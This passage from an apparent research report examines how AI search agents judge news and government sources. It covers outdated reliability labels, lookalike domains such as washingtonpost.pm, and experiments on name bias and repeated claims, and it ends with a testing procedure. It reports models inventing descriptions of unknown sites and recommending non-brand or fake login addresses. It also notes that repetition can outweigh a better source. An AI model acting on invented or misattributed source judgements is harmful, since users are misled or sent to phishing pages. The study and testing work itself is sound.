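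A model trained before the change would probably identify the site as a US government health agency, rate it as highly reliable and state that the CDC sees no link between vaccines and autism. The model would still be right about the type of site and the science, but its answer would no longer match the CDC's page. An agent that opens the page and believes it because of the CDC's reputation will replace a correct answer with a false claim. An agent that ignores the page and answers from memory will be right about vaccines but will credit the CDC with a statement it has withdrawn. A good answer would give the scientific finding and mention separately that the CDC has changed its page.

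A short extract from the page could mislead an agent. The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed, with an asterisk and a footnote explaining that it remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate's health committee. The page will look unchanged if a search result shows only that heading, but the agent will get the opposite message if the result shows only the key points.

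In July 2026 the CDC edited the page again. It replaced the footnote about Cassidy with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, but left the rest unchanged, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). The revised page also cited a recently retracted study, as NOTUS reported in *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. A recent update therefore doesn't mean the content is more accurate.

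Many pediatricians also no longer feel able to send families to the CDC for trustworthy information, and some are writing their own (Brown, 2026, *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*). The altered page is little evidence that the agency's advice on other subjects, such as food poisoning, has become unreliable. But labeling the whole site as trusted is no longer good enough for vaccines. This is a problem both for a model that remembers the site from 2024 and for a developer who put cdc.gov on a list of trusted sites that year.

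### How quickly labels go out of date

If a share *c* of labels changes each year, and changes are equally likely every year, the share still correct after *t* years is

(1 − *c*)^*t*.

The value of *c* depends on the label. For the label "operating newspaper", the closure rate is a rough estimate of *c*. Northwestern University's 2024 survey of American local news found that about 130 newspapers had disappeared in a year, leaving roughly 5,600. At that rate, about 2.3% a year, about 11% of the newspapers operating when a model was trained would be gone five years later.

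Most of those closures won't mislead an agent, because a dead site doesn't appear in search results. Some can, if somebody else starts using the address. However, the 2.3% leaves out papers that kept publishing under a new owner or with far fewer reporters, so it underestimates how often labels that describe quality become outdated.

For reliability ratings, a developer can estimate *c* by comparing two dated copies of the same rating list, counting only changes that would affect what the agent does. If the agent accepts sites that score 60 or more, a fall from 65 to 55 counts, but a fall from 95 to 88 does not. This estimate will probably be a little low, since raters need time to notice that an outlet has changed. Raters may also revise their method, which can change a score even when the outlet has stayed the same.

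If 5% of labels cross the developer's dividing line each year, about 90% of the model's correct labels will still be correct after two years (0.95² ≈ 0.90). On average, this is a smaller problem than the disagreement between models and experts that Yang and Menczer measured, but the risk varies by source. A struggling local paper is more likely than Reuters to become a gambling site, and the model can't tell from memory which papers have done so.

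A model also stays in use long after its training ends. If a company releases a model six months after the training cut-off and an agent uses it for two years, the model's labels for sources are at least two and a half years old by the end. A developer should measure their age from the cut-off, not from the release date.

### Copied news sites and fake government portals

In the cases so far, the address belonged to the organisation the model associates with it. Imitators use lookalike domains and usually copy a trusted site's name and design so that visitors will believe a false article or hand over money or personal details.

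The best-documented campaign against news organisations is Doppelganger, a Russian operation that copied the sites of European and American newspapers from 2022. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 web addresses that it linked to the campaign. One was washingtonpost.pm, which differs from the newspaper's real address, washingtonpost.com, only in its suffix.

In 2023, French authorities exposed the same campaign's copy of the foreign ministry's website, which announced an invented tax to pay for aid to Ukraine. The copy's address ended in gouv.fm instead of gouv.fr. Criminals also use fake portals to steal money. In September 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were imitating its website for reporting internet crime, so people who had already lost money to fraud could be cheated again.

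The copied logo and layout have no effect on an agent that reads only text. It has the name on the page, the article and the address, and only the address reveals the imitation. Models can easily miss a small difference in an address because they process text in chunks that often contain several letters. Several models confused aldf.com with aldf.org even though nobody was trying to trick them, so a deliberate copy would probably fool some of them too.

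Models can also produce the wrong address themselves. In 2025, the British security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the sites of 50 well-known brands. About a third of the domains in the answers did not belong to the brand. Most of these were unregistered or inactive, so a criminal could have claimed some of them. Netcraft also found that Perplexity, an AI search engine, had recommended a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo. The page was on Google's free website service, so checking the domain would only have shown that Google hosted it.

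This is good evidence that chatbots sometimes send people to the wrong website, but it doesn't show how often search agents cite copies of newspaper sites. Copies may be rare in search results, because search engines try to remove them and governments seize their addresses. The models Netcraft tested also had a harder task than a search agent usually does, because they had to recall an address from a name rather than recognise one already in front of them.

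Some sites imitate local newspapers in general rather than a particular one. Dupré's *An Entire “Local Newspaper” Just Shut Down* describes the *South Florida Standard*, which called itself an independent, locally owned news publication. An investigation found that its reporters were AI inventions, and the site shut down. It had no reputation for a model to learn, so any judgment from memory would be a guess based on its name.

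An unofficial copy of a page can be more accurate than the official one. After the CDC changed its page on autism, the older, more accurate version was still available on an unofficial site called Restored CDC. Pharmacy Times' *CDC’s Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging* cites that copy, which preserves the page from December 2024. The copy's address begins with restoredcdc.org and contains "www.cdc.gov" further along, so a program that searches the whole address for "cdc.gov" would wrongly label it an official CDC page.

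### Do models connect a name with an address and an account?

A real organisation also has several identities online. The *New York Times* is "NYT" in conversation, nytimes.com on the web and @nytimes on X. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat such identities alike.

Researchers gave a model two news stories with the same meaning, attributed them to different outlets and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. They did this for every pair of outlets and calculated how often the model chose each outlet. They then repeated the test with web addresses, X handles and X profile URLs in place of the names. If a model associates @nytimes with the *New York Times*, it should choose the handle about as often as the name.

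Many of the models ranked the outlets in a similar order whichever identity they were given. The clearest exception was the fact-checking service of the Associated Press, an American news agency. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its name, but in only 53% when given its handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% when given the address of its X account. The drop didn't occur when the model was given the service's own web address.

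One outlet wins each comparison, so the average across all outlets has to be 50%. A score of 53% means the model treated @apfactcheck as roughly average for the set, not as suspicious. A user would lose the benefit of one of the strongest sources on the list, and the agent's answer wouldn't show why.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the handle may have appeared too rarely in the training data, or that the way the model splits it into chunks may hide the name. They also mention that identities may score differently because a model rates an outlet's social media posts as less reliable than its published articles. That would be reasonable, because posts usually get less editing. But it would lower the scores of all outlets' handles, and these losses would largely cancel out when handles are compared with each other, so a large drop for one service looks more like a failure to recognise it.

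The exceptions tended to be identities that look different from the outlet's name. This suggests that models rely heavily on resemblance, so they can miss a real account with an abbreviated handle and may trust a false account whose handle resembles a famous name. Khan and colleagues warn about such impersonation, but their comparison used only outlets' real names, addresses and accounts. It shows why a false account might work but doesn't measure how often one would.

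If a model connected similar names more readily, it would correctly trust @apfactcheck, but it would also be more likely to trust an impostor whose handle has an extra letter. The better solution is to give the agent a list of the accounts that each organisation links to from its own website, and have a program check for an exact match.

### Checks for each kind of failure

Four fairly simple checks cover most of these cases. In the table, "sometimes" means the check works only if the relevant record is recent or detailed enough.

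| Problem | Exact domain match | Registration date | Official registry | Dated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied news site | Catches it | Often catches it | Doesn't apply | Sometimes |
| Fake government portal | Catches it | Often catches it | Catches it | Sometimes |
| Expired newspaper address with a new owner | Misses it | Catches it | Doesn't apply | Sometimes |
| Outlet sold while still publishing | Misses it | Misses it | Doesn't apply | Sometimes |
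| Altered page on a genuine government site | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it |

**Exact domain match** compares the registered part of a result's address, letter by letter, with a stored address for the organisation. It is fast enough for an agent to run on every result. The stored address should come from a maintained list, because a model can misremember addresses, as Netcraft's test showed. The check would reject washingtonpost.pm and restoredcdc.org but accept dailytidings.com.

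Public records give a registration date for most web addresses. If a newspaper founded in 1876 has an address registered last year, the site is worth checking further. The date resets when an address expires and somebody else registers it, but usually stays the same when the owner sells it. A recent date can also have a legitimate explanation, since a merged newspaper may need a new address.

An official registry, such as CISA's list of .gov names, is the best protection against fake portals. For public bodies with ordinary addresses, a link from a confirmed government site is a reasonable substitute.

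A dated rating shows when an expert last assessed the outlet. If a newspaper was sold in March and the rating is from January, the rating describes the paper under its previous owner. Without a date, the agent can't tell whether a rating is newer than its own memory.

The CDC's page would pass all four checks, because the address is exact and old, the registry confirms the owner, and a rating of the whole site could easily miss one page. To catch the change, the agent has to compare the page with an archived copy or with advice from another medical body, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics. The archived copy would show that the text had changed, but the agent would need the research on vaccines to tell which version was right.

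## How a remembered reputation affects what an agent selects and believes

A correct, current rating attached to the right page helps an agent only if it affects which sources the agent selects and believes. For example, a model might rate Reuters 0.95 and a gossip site 0.2 when asked, but still give equal weight to their conflicting death tolls for the same earthquake. An agent can also rely on a rating too much, by picking a thin Reuters story over a thorough one from a lower-rated site.

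A model's **stated preference** is the rating or ranking it gives sources when asked about them. Its **revealed preference** is the effect a source's name has on the model's other work, such as picking an article or revising an answer. Yang and Menczer's audit measured stated preferences. Users rarely ask an agent to rate its sources, so revealed preferences have more influence on what they read.

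### Choosing between stories with the same meaning

Khan and colleagues also compared these two kinds of preference in their experiment that replaced outlet names with web addresses and handles. They tested twelve fairly small models from six developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. To get a stated preference, they gave a model the names of two outlets and asked it to rank them by journalistic standards. They inferred revealed preferences from the model's choices between pairs of matched stories under different outlets' names.

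If names made no difference, the outlets' win rates would hardly vary. If a model always chose the higher of two outlets in a fixed ranking, the rates would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. The table gives the standard deviations for six of the models, across political news outlets and across online shops.

| Model | News, stated | News, revealed | Shops, stated | Shops, revealed |
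|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 21.1 | 23.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 21.3 | 4.1 | 16.6 | 0.0 |

When asked directly, most of these models rank news outlets about as firmly as the measure can record. Outlet names influence the models less when they choose between articles, but still affect the choice considerably in four of the six.

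The gap between how a model ranks sources and what it chooses is widest for shops. Ministral-8B ranks shops very firmly, but their names made almost no difference when it chose between identical products, possibly because it takes the first offer when two are identical. The researchers controlled for order, so a model that did this would choose each shop about half the time.

A developer therefore can't learn how an agent will behave just by asking the model about its sources. The preferences a model states can differ from those it acts on in order as well as strength. When GPT-4.1-Mini was given follower counts instead of names, it seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but accounts with more followers when choosing between articles.

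Some of the variation is sensible, since a source's reputation in these models depends on the subject. Models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Subject made less difference for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover every subject.

It is less clear where the preferences come from. Outlet names had a much larger effect on Llama-3.1-8B than on DeepSeek-Llama, although the two share a base model and differ only in their later training. A search of ten large collections of training text for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards" found many for Fox News, which ranked low, and few for CNN and the BBC, which ranked high. That isn't too surprising, since people often mention journalistic standards when complaining about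 an outlet.

### Real articles with the names hidden, shown and swapped

An agent seldom sees two stories that differ only in the publisher's name. Khan and colleagues therefore ran a second test with articles from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model received one article of each kind and had to choose the one that best met journalistic standards.

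The researchers repeated the test with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, and with the names swapped between articles. Most of the models, especially the larger ones, favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. Showing the names strengthened this skew, but part of it appeared even when the names were hidden, so the articles themselves must have contributed to it.

Swapping the outlet names gives the clearest evidence that they affect which articles the models choose. When right-leaning articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, the models still favored those names, which means that much of their preference followed the name rather than the text. The smaller models in the same families chose more evenly, whatever the names.

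The models may not have been choosing on political grounds. In Yang and Menczer's data, left-leaning sites had higher expert ratings on average, so a model that simply favoured well-rated outlets would show a similar skew. Favouring those outlets is reasonable when the agent can't check an article's claims, because the outlet's record is fair evidence about them. But it distorts the comparison when the user wants to know which article is better written and better supported.

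### Why telling the model not to be biased barely helped

In another version of the AllSides test, Khan and colleagues instructed the model to ignore its preconceptions about news sources and judge only the article's quality. Its choices changed little, and in some cases its preference for left-leaning and centrist articles grew. They conclude that such an instruction doesn't override large models' trust in certain sources.

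The design of the task probably made the instruction harder to follow. The task still showed the names and asked about journalistic standards, on which the models rank outlets firmly. AllSides also selects publishable articles from working newsrooms, so there may have been few large differences in quality for a model to use instead. Exam boards face a similar problem and usually hide candidates' names, because markers can't reliably ignore a name they have seen.

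Instructions worked better when they specified what to look for. In a separate test with sellers on Amazon, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. Telling it to prioritise delivery speed raised its choice of the fastest offer from 54% to 69%. Prices and delivery dates are printed in the offer, so the model could follow these instructions by comparing them. A developer who wants an agent to compare articles on content alone should remove the outlets' names first.

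### Conflicting facts from sources that don't exist

Agents also have to decide between sources that contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how the type of source affects that decision in 13 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The tests use invented facts and sources, so the models have nothing relevant to remember. Each test shows two tables that disagree on one detail about the same fictional person, building or other subject. A table may come from a government body such as a civil registry, a newspaper such as the *Herald* of an invented town, a private person such as Natalie Kennedy, or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505.

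The researchers measured how much the answer shifts when the sources appear:

preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources).

Here P(A) is the model's probability for answer A, divided by its total probability for A and B. Suppose, for illustration, that table A gives a hall's capacity as 250 and table B gives it as 280. Without sources, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to 250 and 0.36 to 280, so P(A) is 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55. When table A comes from a government registry and table B from a social media account, P(A) rises to 0.70. The model's preference for the registry is therefore 0.70 − 0.55, or 15 percentage points.

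Subtracting the 0.55 removes any existing preference for 250, such as one caused by its table coming first. The researchers also ran each of their 7,440 pairs in both orders.

All 13 models favoured a table with any source over one with none. Overall, they preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, with private people and social media accounts ranked about equally. Eleven models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All of them also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

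A cautious reader might choose roughly the same order, but none of the sources exist, so the extra weight for "government" came entirely from the words in the name. An agent with the same habit would give extra weight to any website whose owner calls it a civil registry.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference was in the same direction as the revealed one and stronger. In 38, about one in five, the two preferences were in opposite directions.

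"I can't tell" is a good answer in these tests. When the option "Can't be answered" was added, seven of the models gave it less than 5% probability on average, with or without sources. Some larger models gave it a much higher probability, but showing them the sources sometimes lowered it, from 59% to 46% for Qwen2.5-32B.

### Repetition can outweigh a better source

The ranking of sources was easy to reverse. The researchers set a government source against social media accounts, which were at opposite ends of the ranking, and presented the social media claim in three ways.

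| How the social media claim appears | Average shift in preference | Favoured source |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table that names two accounts | 6.2 points | Government |

Two independent sources are better evidence than one, so the first result could be reasonable by itself. But one account repeating itself had nearly the same effect, even though repetition adds no evidence. Two accounts named above a single table had little effect, although the number of sources was the same as in the first case. The models seem to respond to how often the claim appears in the text and hardly at all to how many sources support it.

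Search agents often find the same text on many sites because newspapers republish agency reports and content farms copy each other. An agent that finds one official page and four copies of the same false article may favor the copies, even if it can identify the official source.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let repetition influence them reduced the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order.

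Additional training worked better. They made a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained it to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original model answers the same prompt without the repetition. With *D* as a measure of how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's, the training minimises

0.2 × *D*(no repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(repetition).

The first part of the training preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second removes the effect of the repeated table. Both use the original model's answers to the prompt without repetition as the target. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79% when the model chose between a government source and an unattributed claim, and kept about 73% of the original preference. It also worked for types of source absent from the training examples.

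Many developers can't retrain the model they use, but they can have a program find near-identical passages and pass only one to the agent, with a list of the sites that carried it. Copies on the web often differ in wording, so the program will catch fewer of them than it would in an experiment with identical tables.

### Revising an answer after reading a source

Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, tests how far a model revises its own answer to a numerical question when a news site gives a different one. This is a different task from choosing between claims made by two other sources.

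The researchers made each claim by multiplying the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three, then assigned it to a real news site without regard to the site's quality. A model that takes reputation into account should revise its answer more when the claim comes from a more reliable site. Of the 144 American chatbot users who answered the final version of a question about this, 96% agreed that a chatbot should do so.

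In about 670,000 trials with 13 models, the size of the revision had a correlation of only 0.03 with expert ratings of the site and 0.07 with the site's popularity, both close to zero. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had the highest correlation with the expert ratings, at 0.06.

The correlation alone could be misleading because the size of a revision depends on the question. An answer about a country's population can change by millions, while a percentage can't. A second comparison therefore used pairs of trials with the same question and the same false claim but different sites. The more reliable site produced the larger revision in 51% or 52% of pairs, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean that reliability had no effect.

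Another possible explanation is that the models treated the claim as hearsay, since the prompt reported what a site had said. With GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini, the researchers tried two other wordings that presented the claim as something the model had found through its own web search. Neither made a significant difference.

The models were often right to ignore the source. Four in five claims were wrong by a factor of at least two, and a model that already knows the answer should keep it. The models kept a correct answer in 28% of trials and abandoned one in 8%. When they started with a wrong answer and changed it, they moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it. Better use of reputation wouldn't have fixed this in the experiment, because sites with good reputations made as many false claims as those with bad ones, but it probably would help on the real web.

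### Why it helps to ask for a rating first

Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1 before revising its answer, and to revise a lot for highly reliable sites and very little for unreliable ones. They did this to separate poor knowledge of the sites from a failure to act on that knowledge.

The models' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.41, so they were somewhat accurate. The models' revisions correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, even though the prompt told them to use those ratings. The revisions therefore matched the expert ratings poorly both because the models' ratings were imperfect and because the models didn't fully follow them. With this prompt, the correlation between the revisions and the expert ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.09, which is still very low.

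The standard prompt asks only for a number, so the model can't write anything about the source. A written rating becomes part of the text the model works from, and the rule specifies how to use it. The experiment doesn't show whether the rating or the rule helped more. Another prompt described the task as a formal weighing of old and new evidence. It also made the models more sensitive to reliability, but they revised too much and abandoned more correct answers.

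The figure of 0.46 may also be too high, because the prompt shows the claim before it asks for the rating. A model that finds the claim absurd may both rate the site lower and refuse to revise its answer, so ratings and revisions would correlate even if the site's reputation had no influence. An agent's developer can avoid this by getting the rating before the model sees the site's content.

### When only the masthead changes

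An outlet's name has the strongest effect on models that read images. *Brand-as-Memory* tested this with screenshots of news articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as a reservoir repair, under the names of eight news outlets. The main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had to judge whether each screenshot showed "a credible, trustworthy news source".

The score is the log-odds of "yes", the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. The *New York Times*'s score of +6.32 means "yes" is over 500 times as likely as "no", and the *National Enquirer*'s score of −4.59 means "no" is nearly 100 times as likely.

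| Outlet | Score with name | Score with logo only | Model's rank by name | MBFC's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | +6.32 | +4.76 | 1 | 2 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | +6.00 | 2 | 1 |
| *Guardian* | +4.42 | +4.63 | 3 | 3 |
| BBC | +3.91 | +5.92 | 4 | 4 |
| *Daily Mail* | +1.48 | −0.12 | 5 | 7 |
| *Daily Mirror* | +1.06 | +0.94 | 6 | 6 |
| *The Sun* | −0.66 | −0.67 | 7 | 5 |
| *National Enquirer* | −4.59 | −1.08 | 8 | 8 |

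The rank correlation with MBFC is 0.88, but with only eight outlets the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The choice of outlets also makes a high figure likely, because a model that separated the four reputable outlets from the four tabloids but ordered each group at random would score 0.76 on average. Among the three British tabloids, the model's order is the reverse of MBFC's.

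The page layout also differed, with a broadsheet design for the reputable outlets and a tabloid design for the others. This probably explains only a small part of the result, because the two designs scored about 1 point apart without a masthead, while the two groups of outlets scored 5.8 points apart. The model also ranked seven of the outlets in nearly the same order when shown screenshots of their real websites.

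The experiment then compared the influence of the outlet with that of the article's quality. Each article had two versions with the same facts. One named its sources and cited public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational wording.

| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Tabloid | −1.00 | −4.21 |

Changing the outlet moved the score by about 5.8 points on average, about 1.8 times as much as changing the article, which moved it by about 3.3. In six other models, this ratio ranged from 0.44 to 3.44. In the main model, a web address in the browser bar was enough to produce the effect, but a famous journalist's byline was not.

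*Brand-as-Memory* interprets this as the model trusting the outlet's name over the evidence, which seems too strong because the question was about the source. One badly sourced article doesn't make Reuters an untrustworthy outlet, so a sensible person might also give the name more weight. When the question was whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answers followed the text and hardly depended on the outlet. The ratio also depends on the examples, and would be smaller for two outlets with more similar reputations.

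### Where in the model the judgement forms

The main model processes its input in 28 successive layers. To find out where the outlet starts to affect the answer, the researchers copied the model's internal activity at one layer from a *Daily Mail* page to a *National Enquirer* page with the same article. They then measured how far the score moved:

transfer = (score after copying − *Enquirer* score) / (*Mail* score − *Enquirer* score).

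A transfer of 0 means copying the layer had no effect, and 1 means the *Enquirer* page gets the *Mail*'s score. The transfer was at most 0.05 up to layer 18, then rose to 0.37 at layer 19, 0.54 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 21. In InternVL3-8B, a model from a different family, the effect also appeared roughly two-thirds of the way through the layers.

The researchers copied activity only at the last position in the input, from which the model produces its answer. The result therefore shows when the judgement reaches that position, but the model may well retrieve what it remembers about the outlet earlier, at other positions.

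In this test, differences between outlets and differences between articles affected the answer through the same layers and with equal efficiency, with no sign of a special route for reputation. The outlet had the larger effect because the outlets differed more than the articles to begin with.

### Why a name matters in one task and not in another

Outlet names had a large effect on which article a model chose and almost none on how far it revised a number. The choice of models can't explain this difference, because some models were in both experiments. Qwen2.5-7B was the most influenced by the outlet's name of the twelve models that chose between political news articles, but in the revision task, the correlation between how far it revised its number and the outlet's reliability was only 0.03. GPT-4.1-Mini showed a similar contrast.

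| Experiment | Task | What else could decide the answer | Effect of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, matched stories | Choose an article | Almost nothing | Large in most models |
| Khan and colleagues, AllSides | Choose an article | Content and style | Substantial in larger models |
| Schuster and colleagues | Choose between two facts | Repetition, order | Consistent, but repetition reverses it |
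| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Revise a number | The model's own answer, how plausible the claim is | Almost none |
| *Brand-as-Memory* | Judge a source | Quality of the article | Larger than that of the article in most models |

Much of the difference probably comes from the other information the model has. Suppose a model scores two matched articles 7 out of 10 and adds 0.1 for a favoured outlet, so that outlet always wins. If the articles deserve a 7 and an 8, the same 0.1 doesn't change which one wins. In the revision task, the model has its own answer and a claim that is often implausible, so a small bonus for the source would rarely affect the result. The same weak preference can therefore produce both a high win rate and a tiny correlation. This doesn't explain the whole difference, since names also affected the choice between real articles that differed in content.

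The questions also differ in how strongly they direct a model to consider the publisher. "Which article best meets journalistic standards?" encourages it, and "Is this a credible news source?" practically requires it. In the revision task, the question was only "What do you think now?" and the model could reply only with a number. The correlation rose when the prompt brought up reliability.

The experiments also used different measures. Khan and colleagues counted any consistent preference for a name, whether or not the outlet deserved it, while Ashkinaze and colleagues counted only preferences that matched the experts' ratings. A model that always followed the most famous outlet could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. But fame had little effect on the revisions either, so the difference in measures can be only a small part of the explanation.

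Instructions to ignore the outlet barely helped in the AllSides test, but in *Brand-as-Memory* a similar instruction reduced the gap between reputable outlets and tabloids by 89% and more than doubled the effect of the article's quality. That instruction also told the model to weigh the evidence, and the two versions of each article had been written to differ sharply in their sourcing, so the model had something obvious to use instead of the outlet's name. Real articles about the same event may not differ so sharply.

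A search agent does both kinds of task in a single run. It chooses a few pages from a list of results, then takes facts from them. If these findings carry over, reputation will mostly influence which pages the agent opens, and will have much less effect on which of two conflicting figures it believes. None of these experiments followed an agent through both steps. Until one does, a developer who wants reliable sources to count for more in the final answer should add an explicit step that rates each source and applies a rule for resolving conflicts.

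## How to test for invented descriptions of sources

Rating sources helps an agent only if the model bases the ratings on something it learned about those sources. The procedure below tests this with the model's search tool switched off, using 300 real sites, 100 invented ones and 50 pairs of easily confused addresses. It has several steps because no single one catches every kind of error.

| Step | What it detects | What it misses |
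|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample real sites by group | Groups of sites with many wrong labels | Lucky guesses |
| 2. Add invented domains | Descriptions with no knowledge behind them | Confusion between real organisations |
| 3. Add confusable pairs | Mistaken identity | Errors about sites with distinctive names |
| 4. Ask for checkable facts | Right labels based on false descriptions | Poor judgement about a correctly identified site |
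| 5. Repeat the question | Guesses that vary | Errors that the model makes every time |
| 6. Compare models | Errors that one model makes alone | Errors that the models share |
| 7. Hide or swap names | Whether the name drives the agent's choices | Whether the reputation is deserved |

The tester should also run the same sites through both Yang and Menczer's prompt, which lets the model decline, and the agent's own prompt, which may not. Comparing the results shows how many labels the agent gives only because its prompt requires one.

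### Drawing the sample

The best place to find real sites is the agent's own search logs. If the agent isn't running yet, the tester can put typical queries into a search engine and collect the results. Most results will come from well-known sites, which the model rarely misdescribes, so a simple random sample would waste most of the effort. A better sample has 100 well-known sites, 100 obscure ones and 100 that are newer than the model.

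Each group should also include several languages, countries and types of site. Quotas for each language, country and type are enough to show, for example, that the model does worse on French sites than on English ones. Covering every combination isn't practical, since three groups, five languages and four types already make 60 combinations, which would require 300 sites at five per combination.

The new sites have to have appeared after the training cut-off of the newest model in the test, or that model may have read about them. The date of a site's first archived copy is reasonable evidence of its age. Yang and Menczer took their sites from a popularity ranking dated September 2022, so their audit couldn't show how the models handle sites that appeared after training. For general knowledge, Wu and colleagues collected news reports and paper abstracts published between March and November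 2025, after most of their models' training had ended.

The tester then needs correct labels. Registries can establish the type of many sites, and two independent raters can judge reputations. The tester should keep sites on which the raters disagree in the sample but score them separately, because a "wrong" label there may only match one side of a dispute.

### Inventing newspapers and government offices

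Any confident description a model gives of a site that never existed is a hallucination. Schuster and colleagues published a method for generating plausible names, which they used to test whether a model follows one or the other of two conflicting sources. They collected the names of American newspapers from MBFC, used a program to blank out the place names, and kept the 59 most common patterns as templates. They then filled these templates, such as "The [place] Herald", with fictional places. They made names for government bodies in the same way, from templates such as "Civil Registry of [place]".

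A tester can turn these names into addresses, such as melvidraherald.com for a newspaper in the fictional Melvidra. An unknown place may make it obvious that the newspaper is invented, so about half the addresses should use real towns that have no such newspaper. It is harder to verify that a newspaper never existed in a real town, because a small paper may have closed decades ago. Before using a name, the tester should check the domain registration, a web archive and a newspaper archive.

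Names from novels and films are a poor choice for this test. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates fictional names from newly invented ones because many fictional names probably appear in training data. A model that links dailyplanet.com with Superman is recalling something from training rather than inventing a description. The list of test names should also stay private, since later models could learn from a published list that the names are fake.

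Scoring is simple if the model declines to describe the site or describes it confidently. An answer such as "the name suggests a local paper, but I don't know it" passes unless the model also adds a label.

The result also helps estimate how many labels for real sites are guesses. Suppose a model describes 30 of the 100 invented sites and labels 58 of the 100 obscure real ones. Assume it labels every familiar site and guesses about unfamiliar real sites as often as about invented ones. Then 40 of the real sites are familiar and it guesses about 18 of the other 60, so 18 of its 58 labels, or 31%, are guesses. The second assumption is weaker, although Jung and Gonen found that models treat invented names and rare real ones fairly similarly.

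### Pairs that differ by a few characters

To test for mistaken identity, the error behind aldf.com, the tester needs two similar addresses with different owners rather than invented domains. For example, nature.com belongs to the publisher of the journal *Nature*, and nature.org belongs to the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity. The US Justice Department runs ada.gov, which is about disability law, while the American Dental Association owns ada.org.

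Capable models can probably identify those four sites, so most of the 50 pairs should be more obscure. One way to find such pairs is to change the suffix of sites in the main sample and check whether someone else owns the resulting address. The model should get each address in a separate conversation, because showing both together would reveal that the sites differ.

A pair should count as correct only if both answers are correct. A model that ignores suffixes and always names the more famous organisation will get half the addresses right but none of the pairs, so scoring addresses separately would overstate its ability.

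The tester can also find some errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked models about a claim and its opposite separately in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. For a source, the two claims might be "a government runs this site" and "no government runs this site". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them.

This check misses errors when a model rejects the true claim and accepts the false one, because those answers are consistent. In tests on other subjects, Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes and found that contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the dataset. The check is therefore useful for a first pass over thousands of sites, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model's description is accurate.

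### Asking for facts along with the label

For every site, the model should also name the owner, the country and the founding year, because these answers can be checked. Loru and colleagues asked for keywords to justify each reliability label. Those keywords are useful for studying how a model judges sites, but nobody can look up whether they are true.

| | Description true | Description false |
|---|---|---|
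| **Label right** | Probably real knowledge | Lucky guess or mistaken identity |
| **Label wrong** | Poor judgement, or a disputed rating | Invented or mistaken source |

A test that checks only labels counts both cells in the top row as successes. The top-right cell matters because a model that labeled one site correctly by luck may mislabel the next.

Some facts are too easy to guess. A model that answers "United States" for every English-language .com site will often be right, so the country should count for less than the owner or the founding year. The tester should also record false details separately from invented organisations, because a model that gives the right owner but the wrong year hasn't necessarily invented the whole organisation.

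Asking for facts may also change the label, because the model has to recall something about the site before judging it. If the agent's normal prompt asks only for a label, the tester should run some of the sites with that prompt and compare the labels.

Checking the answers can introduce its own errors. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for academic references and compared 69,557 of them with three databases. A program scored each match from 0 to 100 and counted any reference below 80 as hallucinated. That threshold labels 42% of the references as hallucinated, while a threshold of 65 labels 17%.

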